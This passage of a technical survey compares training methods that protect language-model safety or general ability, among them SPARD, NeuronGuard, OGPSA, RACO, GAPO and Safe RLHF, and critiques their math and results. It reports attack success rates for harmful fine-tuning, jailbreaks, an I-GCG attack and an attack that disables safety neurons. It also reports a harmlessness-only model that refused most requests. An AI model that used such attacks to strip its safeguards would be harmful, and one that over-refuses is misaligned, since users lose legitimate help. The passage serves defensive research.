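*SPARD* (2026) treats safety as a constraint and requires the safety loss to stay at or below a threshold τ. It first takes a task step. If the safety loss Lₛₐ𝒻ₑ is then above τ, it moves the parameters by −α g₂, where

α = min( (Lₛₐ𝒻ₑ − τ) / |g₂|², η ),

and η limits the size of the correction.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the safety loss starts exactly at the threshold. A task step of size 0.01 along (4, 0) raises the safety loss by 0.024. Since |g₂| = 1, α is also 0.024 if the limit allows it. The two moves together then equal a step of size 0.01 along (2.56, 1.92), the same step that one-way projection gives without the added safety gradient.

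Unlike projection, SPARD applies no correction while the safety loss is below the threshold τ, so training on the task can raise the loss up to that point. Because SPARD uses the measured loss, it also responds to rises caused by curvature or Adam's rescaling, which a gradient test can miss. However, the correction is limited, so one step may not bring the loss back below τ. The provider also has to choose τ, and a low loss on a small safety set does not guarantee that the model will refuse other harmful requests.

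### NeuronGuard: choosing the gradient at random

*NeuronGuard* addresses a different threat. The fine-tuning data is harmless, but the attacker acts after training, by using jailbreak prompts or disabling the neurons the model relies on to refuse. The method therefore tries to spread the ability to refuse over more neurons.

NeuronGuard trains a simple linear classifier on the activations in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It treats the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in the classifier as critical for safety, and updates this list every 200 steps. Its safety loss has three parts, which train the model to refuse harmful prompts with all neurons active, to refuse them with the critical neurons switched off, and to give similar token probabilities in both cases.

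When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, projects it to be orthogonal to the other, and adds the two. The paper says that this ensures both objectives always make progress in directions that do not oppose each other, but this isn't true in general. The table applies the rule to the two-parameter example, with a step size of 0.01:

| Gradient that NeuronGuard projects | Update | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
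|---|---|---|---|
| Task | (1.96, 2.72) | −0.078 | −0.010 |
| Safety | (4, 0.8) | −0.160 | +0.018 |
| Average of the two | (2.98, 1.76) | −0.119 | +0.004 |

Projecting the safety gradient protects the task, but it leaves in place the part of the task gradient that raises the safety loss. On average, the rule raises the safety loss whenever the task gradient is more than (2 − cos²) / |cos| times as long as the safety gradient. In the example, the limit is 2.7 and the actual ratio is 4. At a cosine of −0.1 the limit is about 20, so the problem may be rare when conflict is mild. A provider that wants safety to take priority would still do better to project only the task gradient.

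NeuronGuard's test results are nevertheless strong. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on film reviews, an attack that disabled safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 22% with SafeNeuron, the best earlier defence, and 4% with NeuronGuard. Five kinds of jailbreak each succeeded at most 1% of the time against NeuronGuard, compared with 15% to 35% without a defence. These figures are averages over ten random seeds. Task accuracy fell by only one point on film reviews, but Qwen's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 65% to 58%.

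Much of the protection seems to come from how NeuronGuard chooses neurons. Replacing its regularly updated list with SafeNeuron's fixed one raised the neuron attack's success rate from 4% to 29%. The paper also tested versions without projection and with both gradients projected, and reports that every variant had either a higher attack success rate or lower accuracy than the full method. With the full method, halving or doubling the weight on the safety loss left attack success at or below 8% for all six attacks. This suggests the full method does not depend on precise tuning, but it does not show how well a version without projection would perform at its own best weight.

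### Independent evidence

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from the papers that introduced them, and none of the three compares its method with either of the others.

An independent replication should use several sources of harmful data, because some do far more damage than others. When *GradShield* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, attack success reached 98% with one harmful dataset and 16% with another. SafeGrad's harmful examples, trusted examples and test prompts all come from BeaverTails or an extended version of it. The trusted examples therefore probably resemble the attack and the test more closely than they would if a customer uploaded an unfamiliar kind of harmful data.

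## Preserving general ability while training for safety

A developer can limit the alignment tax by projecting the safety gradient during safety training to protect general ability. This reverses the approach of SafeGrad and SPF, which project the task gradient to protect safety. OGPSA, by Sun and colleagues, projects the safety gradient using ideas adapted from continual learning, which studies how to train one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones.

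### Two constraints from continual learning

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores a few examples from every earlier task. At each step, GEM compares the new task's gradient with the gradient of the loss on each earlier task's examples. If the new gradient conflicts with any of these, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that conflicts with none. To first order, the losses on those examples can then fall but not rise.

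GEM applies all the constraints at once, so one projection cannot undo another, as can happen in PCGrad. In the three-gradient example, it would change g₁ = (−1, −2, 1) to (0, 0, 1), which conflicts with neither g₂ nor g₃. A-GEM, a version that needs less computation, averages the earlier tasks' gradients into one, so the method becomes an ordinary one-way projection.

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) is stricter, because it prevents both first-order increases and first-order decreases in the network's outputs on earlier examples. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store the gradients of these outputs and make every new update perpendicular to all of them. They use output gradients instead of loss gradients because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network already fits well, so it provides little information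 about what to preserve.

One comparison of the methods used five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After a model had trained on all five in turn, its accuracy on the first was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with OGD and 85.5% with A-GEM. Training on all the data together gave 93.2%. On the other four tasks, OGD and A-GEM were within two points of each other.

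GEM's weaker constraint also lets new training improve old tasks. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on rotated digits with one pass through the data, its accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 points as it learned later ones. With five passes, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2 points.

### How OGPSA works

OGPSA uses the stricter constraint, but with loss gradients. Sun and colleagues protect helpfulness with 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and truthfulness with 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with false ones. Training then proceeds as follows:

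1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference dataset.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. Scale the first gradient to length 1. From each later gradient, subtract its components along the earlier unit vectors, then scale what remains to length 1, or drop it if almost nothing remains.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ.
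4. Pass the result to the optimizer.

K, the number of training steps between refreshes, is 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 5 for DPO. Training on 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128 therefore involves about eight refreshes over three epochs of supervised fine-tuning and about 16 over one epoch of DPO.

The projected gradient gives the steepest descent in the safety loss that leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. The safety gradient can be written as g = p + q, where p lies in the span of the reference gradients and q is perpendicular to that span. Any unit vector v that leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order is perpendicular to p, so g · v = q · v. This product is at most |q|, and it equals |q| only when v points along q, the vector that OGPSA computes.

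In the two-parameter example, let g₁ = (4, 0) be the gradient for general ability and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) the safety gradient. The unit vector along g₁ is (1, 0), and removing the component of g₂ in that direction leaves (0, 0.8). The inner product of this projected gradient with g₂ is 0.64, compared with 1.0 without projection. To first order, projection therefore reduces safety progress by 36% and keeps the general loss level instead of letting it rise.

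The protection depends on how accurate the reference gradients are. If half the squared length of a reference gradient is batch noise, projecting against it removes only about half of the conflict with the true gradient. The reference gradients also become outdated between refreshes. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 1.50% after DPO, no better than the 1.57% without OGPSA. Refreshing them every five steps gave 3.35%.

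*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) records the inputs that each weight matrix receives on general data, then projects the safety gradient for that matrix so that its product with those inputs is zero. Under plain gradient descent, a step of any size then preserves the matrix's outputs for those inputs, not only the loss. The paper concludes that such updates do not degrade general ability, but this follows only for text whose inputs to each layer lie within the span of the recorded ones.

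### Agreement that OGPSA discards

OGPSA does not check whether the gradients conflict. If the safety gradient were (0.6, 0.8), a step along it would improve both objectives, yet OGPSA would still reduce it to (0, 0.8). The developer would lose 36% of the safety progress and all of the improvement in general ability. GEM would leave this gradient unchanged. The steepest-descent proof is correct, but it applies only to updates that hold the reference losses constant. Updates that are also allowed to lower those losses can make faster progress on safety.

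*Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a new task's gradient is sufficiently aligned with an old one's, an unprojected step can lower the combined loss at least as much as a projected one. The paper's method therefore decides for each layer whether to project. A developer could similarly adapt OGPSA by using GEM's constraint on the two reference gradients, with very little extra computation.

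### What the average gain hides

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and with one after the other. They summarize the results as an average gain, which is the mean percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen: plain | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: plain | Llama: OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 33.91% | 39.06% | 20.19% | 31.50% |
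| DPO | 16.69% | 31.44% | 4.54% | 24.93% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 33.98% | 42.74% | 19.74% | 32.98% |

Because these are relative changes, benchmarks with low starting scores dominate the average. The original Llama answers only 1.90% of SimpleQA questions correctly. After sequential training, it answers 0.28% correctly with the plain method and 3.28% with OGPSA. This three-point difference equals 158 percentage points of relative change and contributes 15.8 points to the difference in average gain, which is more than OGPSA's whole advantage on Llama. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA's average gain would fall from 31.4% to 28.6% on Llama and rise from 47.1% to 48.5% on Qwen.

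Sun and colleagues themselves advise reading the average alongside the individual scores. Plain averages of the four safety tests and the six ability tests give a clearer picture of sequential training:

| Method | Qwen: safety | Qwen: ability | Llama: safety | Llama: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Plain safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
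| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Merged with the original model | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| Low-rank adapter | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

By this measure, OGPSA still recovers most of the lost ability and keeps almost all of the added safety. Mixing in general data and merging (averaging the weights of the trained and original models) preserve about as much ability but lose much of the safety improvement. The largest recovery is in following instructions, where Qwen scores 52% after plain training and 64% with OGPSA, and Llama scores 43% and 58%. But all four safety tests use harmful prompts and reward refusal or resistance, so they would not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests.

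OGPSA also did better than plain training against I-GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text that will make the model comply. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests to the original Qwen. After supervised training, it succeeded on 32% with the plain method and 26% with OGPSA. After DPO, it succeeded on 54% with the plain method and 24% with OGPSA.

The comparison with data mixing is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples with the 10,000 safety examples, and a smaller share of general data might have kept the model safer. Plain mixing can be a strong baseline. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* that training directly on stored examples beat A-GEM on four image benchmarks. On one of them, the advantage was 1.7 points with one stored example per class and over 5 points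 with 13. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) gives a likely reason: GEM uses its stored examples only to limit the updates and never trains on them. OGPSA does the same with its reference examples. A fairer test would train on the safety data plus OGPSA's own 400 reference examples, at several relative weights.

The adapter result may also depend on the settings. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for adapters, compared with 0.000001 for DPO on the full model.

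### Does OGPSA work for the reason given?

Two of the ablation results are hard to explain by first-order preservation alone, because the theory predicts that projection slows safety training. With DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raised the jailbreak-resistance score from 63.6 to 72.6, and refreshing the reference gradients every two steps instead of five raised it to 80.6. The projection may be acting partly as a regularizer, or it may keep the model from learning a narrow way of refusing that jailbreaks easily get around.

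The choice of reference data also affects how well the model keeps its general abilities. With supervised training, protecting only helpfulness raised Qwen's SimpleQA score from 0.79% to 1.16%, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.70%. Sun and colleagues take such results as evidence that the reference data should match the abilities the developer wants to keep. But using 200 mathematics problems as reference data raised the score to 3.44%, almost as high as with the truthfulness data, even though SimpleQA does not test mathematics. The mathematics data also preserved instruction-following better than the helpfulness data did (60.6% compared with 58.0%).

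Measuring how much of the safety gradient OGPSA removes would help explain these results. Sun and colleagues leave this for future work, along with equal-compute baselines, tests against adaptive attacks, and larger models. They also describe the guarantee as local, since it covers small steps and the chosen reference losses, not every ability a benchmark might test. The tables don't report the spread between runs. On one test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, what appears to be the same setup scores 89.97 in the main results and 87.07 in an ablation, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

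### Softening the projection when gradients are noisy

Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, argue that a full projection puts too much trust in noisy gradients. They work on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, in which the model earns rewards for correct answers while a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model. Their method, probabilistic conflict resolution (PCR), protects the KL loss, which stands in for general ability. When the reward gradient gᵣ conflicts with the KL gradient gₖ, PCR replaces it with

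gᵣ − α (gᵣ · gₖ / |gₖ|²) gₖ, where α = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σₖ²).

Here σᵣ² and σₖ² are the noise variances of the two gradients. Setting α = 1 gives the usual one-way projection, and α = 0 leaves the reward gradient unchanged. If the reward gradient is (4, 0), the KL gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and both are equally noisy, then α is 0.5 and the update is (3.28, 0.96). The update's inner product with the KL gradient is −1.2, half the original −2.4, so the step still raises the KL loss.

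Qiang and colleagues prove that this α minimizes the expected squared error of the update along the KL gradient. The proof assumes that the ideal movement in that direction is a random quantity with mean zero and variance σₖ². But σₖ² measures how noisy the KL gradient is, not how far the model should move. The formula also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the KL loss by ten multiplies σₖ² by 100 and lowers α from 0.5 to about 0.01, so giving the protected loss more weight removes almost all of its protection.

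To save computation, PCR changes the gradients only in the model's feed-forward layers, which Qiang and colleagues regard as its main store of knowledge. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training (GRPO) | Best earlier method | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
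| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.1% | 65.1% | 66.5% | 67.6% |

PCR also did better than fixed values of α (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), which supports adapting α to the noise. None of the experiments had a safety objective. If a developer used PCR to protect safety, a small safety batch would make the safety gradient noisier, and PCR would then protect it less. Using a larger safety batch would be a better response to the noise.

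### Choosing which objective to protect

Protecting an objective can only preserve what the model has already learned, so the choice depends largely on the stage of training. The same developer might therefore protect general ability during safety training and then protect safety when customers fine-tune the model. In the example, a step size of 0.01 gives these changes:

| Training on | Protected objective | Change in ability loss | Change in safety loss |
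|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | none | +0.024 | −0.010 |
| Safety | general ability | 0 | −0.006 |
| Ability | none | −0.160 | +0.024 |
| Ability | safety | −0.102 | 0 |

The protected loss stays level, and the conflict slows progress only on the other objective. At a cosine of −0.95 between the two gradients, that objective would lose 90% of its progress. When general ability is the protected objective, safety training therefore slows most where the two conflict most.

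Some of that conflict may be intentional. Suppose the reference data includes chemistry questions, and the safety data trains the model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. The gradient from the chemistry questions could then conflict with the gradient from the refusals, and OGPSA would remove part of the update the developer wanted. Reference data that contains answers to harmful requests would be worse. Developers should check the reference set for such material as carefully as the safety data.

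The developer also has to decide how much safety to require before training ends. OGPSA sets no minimum, and its projection can leave a model less safe than plain training would in the same number of steps. If the model isn't safe enough, the developer can accept some loss of ability and train for longer, remove a reference dataset, or project out only part of the conflicting component.

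## Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in preference training

One-way projection fits poorly when a model is trained to be helpful and harmless at once, because the model is still learning both and has no finished ability to protect. RACO, a preference-training method from Chen and colleagues, follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights the user chooses, and corrects it towards whichever objective is improving least. In their safety tests, it did somewhat better than the plain weighted sum. Other methods use reward models instead of preference pairs. Safe RLHF replaces the weights with a limit on how harmful the responses may be.

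### How RACO corrects the weighted gradient

RACO has one DPO loss per objective, and the user supplies weights wᵢ that add up to one. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every DPO loss, and the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢ gᵢ.
2. Find the correction weights pᵢ by solving CAGrad's dual problem.
3. Replace each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and wᵢ.
4. Form G = Σ pᵢ gᵢ with the clipped weights, and update the model along g₀ + c |g₀| G / |G|.

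Without step 3, this is ordinary CAGrad with the user's weighted gradient in place of the average. Chen and colleagues added the clipping because CAGrad can over-correct. If the user gives one objective a weight of 0.2, the weighted gradient will often work against that objective. CAGrad then pushes the update back towards it, even though the user cares less about it.

Clipping has no effect in some of the cases where the correction is most one-sided. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted gradient is (−0.28, 0.64), and following it would raise the helpfulness loss. With c = 0.4, all the correction weight goes to helpfulness. Clipping lowers that weight from 1 to 0.2, but step 4 divides by the length of G, which restores the correction to its full size. The final update is almost exactly (0, 0.64),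 so the helpfulness loss stays level. Progress on harmlessness falls by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 per unit of step size, which a developer who gave harmlessness 80% of the weight may not want.

With two objectives, clipping changes the update only if both correction weights are positive. This happens when CAGrad's correction is strong enough to make both losses fall equally fast.

Chen and colleagues illustrate that case with a model with two parameters and two prompts. The two objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and conflict on both prompts. CAGrad gives the first objective a correction weight of 0.69, which clipping reduces to 0.05. The losses start at 1.41 and 0.41, which gives a weighted loss of 0.46.

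| Method | First loss, 1 step | Second loss, 1 step | Weighted loss, 1 step | First loss, 100 steps | Second loss, 100 steps | Weighted loss, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

On the first step, CAGrad lowers both losses, while the clipped version raises the first loss by more than the plain weighted sum does. Clipping makes the correction almost parallel to the weighted gradient (their cosine rises from −0.46 to 0.98), so the update is close to a plain step multiplied by 1 + c. Clipping therefore gives the lowest weighted loss after one step, but after 100 steps the plain weighted sum has the lowest of the three.

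The clipping still helped in the language-model experiments. Chen and colleagues trained summarization models with and without it, at five settings of the weights on the objectives. It clearly improved the results when the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, whichever objective had the larger weight. It made less difference near equal weights, where it acted less often.

### What the theorems promise

RACO's main theorem extends CAGrad's convergence result to the user's weights and the clipped correction. Under the same assumptions, every limit point of training is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Plain training on the weighted sum satisfies the same theorem with a tighter bound. The proof uses only the fact that the correction has length at most c |g₀|, so the theorem would also hold if the correction pointed in a random direction at every step. The theorem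 therefore shows that the correction does no lasting harm to the weighted loss, but it gives no reason to prefer RACO to the weighted sum.

A second theorem is that clipping can speed up training with two objectives, in the sense that the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss is never smaller than with unclipped CAGrad. The theorem does not compare clipping with training on the plain weighted sum. The gain comes from bringing the correction closer to the weighted gradient. The best correction by this measure is the weighted gradient itself, which amounts to plain training with a higher learning rate.

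As with the original CAGrad, any practical advantage must come from the path training takes. Chen and colleagues note that their theory does not cover batch noise or performance on new data, so only experiments can show whether there is an advantage.

### Pairs with opposite winners

The better response in a pair under one objective can be the worse one under another. In Chen and colleagues' first summarization task, people judged which of two summaries was better, and the shorter summary automatically counted as the more concise one. People judged the longer summary better in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so the two objectives conflicted in those pairs.

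The two DPO gradients on such a pair point in exactly opposite directions. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), writes the gradient for one pair in a form that makes this easy to see:

(q − Y) v.

Here q is the model's preference for the first response relative to the reference model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The label Y is 1 if it favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. The vector v depends on the pair but not on the objective. If the quality label favours the first response and the conciseness label favours the second, their gradients are (q − 1) v and q v, respectively.

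No update can improve both losses on that pair, so every value of q is Pareto optimal. A weighted sum can still reach all of these trade-offs, unlike on a concave front, where it misses some balanced solutions. If quality has weight w, the weighted loss on the pair is lowest at q = w, so a weight of 0.8 teaches the model an 80% preference for the better summary.

The opposed pairs also explain what happens early in training. At the start, the model equals the reference, so q is ½ on every pair. Let the first response in each pair be the better summary. Let a be the part of the average v that comes from pairs with the same winner, and b the part from pairs with opposite winners. The quality gradient is then −½ (a + b), the conciseness gradient is −½ (a − b), and the weighted gradient is

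−½ (a + (2w − 1) b).

When helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, the preference pairs on which they disagree cancel out, so the first training step uses only the pairs on which they agree. The pairs on which they disagree have more influence as the weights become more unequal.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a and b are perpendicular and have lengths in the ratio 40 to 60. The plain weighted sum then improves both objectives only if the weight on quality is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At 0.8, it makes conciseness worse. RACO with c = 0.4 would improve both at that weight, but its first step would point in the same direction as a plain weighted sum with a quality weight of about 0.62. Part of RACO's benefit at unequal weights may therefore come from moving the weights back towards the middle. In a comparison at a single setting, this effect would look like evidence of a better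 method.

### The summarization results

Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with quality weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They compared RACO with the plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the objectives' weights during training without reward models or a reference model. RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models. In the unequal-weight runs they show step by step, the other two methods generally improved the objective with more weight at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

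The scores for this task leave limited room for joint improvement. For each objective, the score is the average over held-out pairs of σ( log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the response that the objective prefers. If the objectives prefer opposite responses, the two scores on that pair add up to 1, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. Any gain in quality on such a pair is an equal loss in conciseness. If 60% of the held-out pairs are opposed and the average score on the others is s, then

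quality score + conciseness score = 0.6 + 0.8 s.

A joint gain can come only from the 40% of pairs on which the objectives agree. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the sum rises from 1.08 to 1.16. A curve that lies further out means RACO ranked more of the agreeing pairs correctly or with more confidence. Reporting s for each method would show this directly. Training with DPO on the agreeing pairs alone would be a useful baseline, because it might raise s just as much without any gradient correction.

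However, dropping the conflicting pairs discards useful information. The model can learn from them where on the trade-off it should settle, and what they show about each objective may carry over to other prompts. Vu and colleagues report that leaving out all conflicting pairs can make alignment worse. Their own method chooses which labels to pay for, and it keeps conflicting pairs when their labels seem informative. All the methods they compare, including their own, train with RACO's clipped CAGrad, so their results do not test the gradient correction.

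A model can write a new summary that is both better and shorter than the two in the dataset, so the limit on joint gains does not apply to text it generates. Chen and colleagues' second task is therefore more informative. They trained for quality and faithfulness, generated summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts, and scored them with two separate judge models. RACO again had the better curve on both models, with the largest advantage at the most unequal weights.

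### The safety results

For safety, Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.1 then compared RACO's responses with those of the other methods, under instructions to consider both objectives but put harmlessness first. These are RACO's win rates:

| Weight on helpfulness | Compared with | Qwen instruct | Qwen base | Gemma instruct | Gemma base |
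|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Weighted sum | 63.9% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.2 | AMoPO | 78.9% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | Weighted sum | 50.6% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | AMoPO | 59.0% | 49.4% | 47.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.8 | Weighted sum | 53.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| 0.8 | AMoPO | 66.3% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 76.5% |

RACO scored below 50% in six of the 24 comparisons, all at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5 on Qwen base or Gemma instruct. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful, and that the judge prioritized harmlessness. That trade-off is expected from a method that corrects towards the objective with less weight. It suits someone who wants balance but is a poor result for anyone who set a high harmlessness weight to get a very safe model.

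The test set also seems to have only 83 prompts. Every win rate in the table is consistent with that number if ties count as half a win, and it is the size of the red-teaming set from Safe RLHF, whose evaluation Chen and colleagues follow. With 83 prompts, a win rate has to exceed about 61% to be unlikely to arise by chance. Nine of the 24 comparisons exceed that, but only three of the 12 against the weighted sum do. RACO's average win rate against the weighted sum is 57%, which suggests a real but modest advantage.

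Unequal tuning could account for some of RACO's advantage. Chen and colleagues tried several values of RACO's parameter c for each model family and chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruct models, 0.7 for Gemma instruct, and 0.8 for the base models. Otherwise they used the default DPO settings of TRL, a training library, for all the methods, and they report no tuning for the baselines beyond the five weights. The default learning rate may suit RACO better than the weighted sum. In a narrower test on summaries, changing c from 0.35 to 0.45 made little difference, so RACO does not seem to need very precise tuning, although the test covered little of the range from 0.4 to 0.8.

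Chen and colleagues also include sample responses from models trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8. When a user said they planned to break someone's bicycle brakes, the Gemma base model trained with AMoPO called it a great plan. The version trained with the weighted sum advised against it but misread the situation, and the RACO version told the user not to do it. Hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but this one shows the kind of failure that a low harmlessness weight can cause.

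### GAPO: conflict avoidance with reward models

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies MGDA to reinforcement learning from human feedback. One reward model scores helpfulness, another scores harmlessness, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) provides a gradient for each. Plain MGDA gives more weight to short gradients, which often belong to an objective that needs little further improvement. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length to the power p, where p is 1 or 2, before applying MGDA.

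With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO's MGDA step always gives both normalized gradients the same weight, because the shortest combination of two vectors of equal length is their average. The resulting direction lies halfway between the gradients, as with Nash-MTL and IMTL-G. In the running example, the objective with the longer gradient then improves four times as fast as the other, or 16 times as fast with p = 2.

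Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the two objectives. These are the average reward-model scores on its test prompts, along with the share of responses that the harmlessness model counts as harmless:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
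| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on each objective alone showed how strongly the two conflict. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most requests, and the one trained only for helpfulness gave harmful responses more than half the time. GAPO beat plain MGDA on both scores, with most of the gain in harmlessness. It also beat MGDA on prompts from HH-RLHF, where GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56 for helpfulness and 9.82 for harmlessness, compared with 10.90 and 8.22 for MGDA.

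The same reward models provided both the training signal and the test scores, so some of the gains could come from exploiting flaws in those models. Li and colleagues partly address this by having GPT-4o compare responses on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO did well on both sets with p = 1, and clearly better than with p = 2.

Li and colleagues save memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer. Gradients in the other layers may conflict, so the guarantee that both objectives improve does not extend to the full model.

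P-GAPO, a second version, drops MGDA and takes a weighted sum of the normalized gradients, with weights set by the user. The resulting update can worsen the objective with less weight. If the weights sum to 1 and the cosine between the gradients is −0.6, both objectives improve only when the smaller weight is above 0.375.

Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with training on a weighted sum of the two rewards, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO generally did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. RACO showed the opposite pattern on summaries, with its largest gains at the extreme weights. The same weight also has a different effect in each method, because the scale of each reward affects the weighted sum but not P-GAPO. Putting the fixed rewards on a common scale before summing them would give a stronger baseline.

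### GD2PO: dropping responses on which the rewards disagree

Some methods detect conflict among the rewards without comparing gradients. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An earlier method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up.

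GD2PO checks the separate advantages first. Its hard version ignores every response whose advantage is positive on one reward and negative on another. Its softer version divides the absolute value of the weighted sum of the advantages by the sum of their absolute values, and ignores the response if this ratio is at or below a threshold such as 0.8. With equal weights, advantages of +1 and −0.9 give a ratio of 0.05, so both versions ignore the response. With +1 and −0.05 the ratio is 0.9, and only the hard version ignores it. GD2PO then reduces the influence of prompts for which it ignored many of the responses.

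When two rewards conflict on a single response, one raises the probability of that text and the other lowers it, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for an opposed DPO pair. Gradient methods such as PCGrad use only the average over the batch, in which many of these conflicts have already cancelled out.

On a helpfulness and harmlessness task, Liu and colleagues report these average scores over three sets of prompts:

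| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, hard | GD2PO, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |

The improvements over GDPO are small, and the table does not show how much results varied between runs. Harmlessness scores also rose slightly, so the hard version did not become more helpful by becoming less safe. Liu and colleagues did not compare GD2PO with any method that resolves conflict between gradients.

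GD2PO could still discard the examples that matter most for safety. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might have an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness. GDPO would add these together, get −0.5, and make the answer less likely, while both versions of GD2PO would ignore it. They would also ignore a refusal that scores well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of mostly ordinary instructions, so the experiments probably contained few such cases. A developer who trains on dangerous requests should check how many harmful answers and refusals the filter removes.

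### Safe RLHF: harmlessness as a constraint

All the methods so far trade harmlessness against helpfulness. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF (2023) instead makes harmlessness a constraint. As Li and colleagues describe it, a cost model gives more harmful responses higher scores, and training maximizes the helpfulness reward, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to a cost of at most zero.

Training enforces the limit through a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable weight on the cost. The model follows the helpfulness gradient plus λ times the cost gradient. After measuring the average cost C, the basic version of the method updates the multiplier by the rule

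λ ← max( 0, λ + α (C − limit) ),

where α is a small step size. The weight on harmlessness keeps growing while the responses are too harmful, and shrinks towards zero once they are within the limit.

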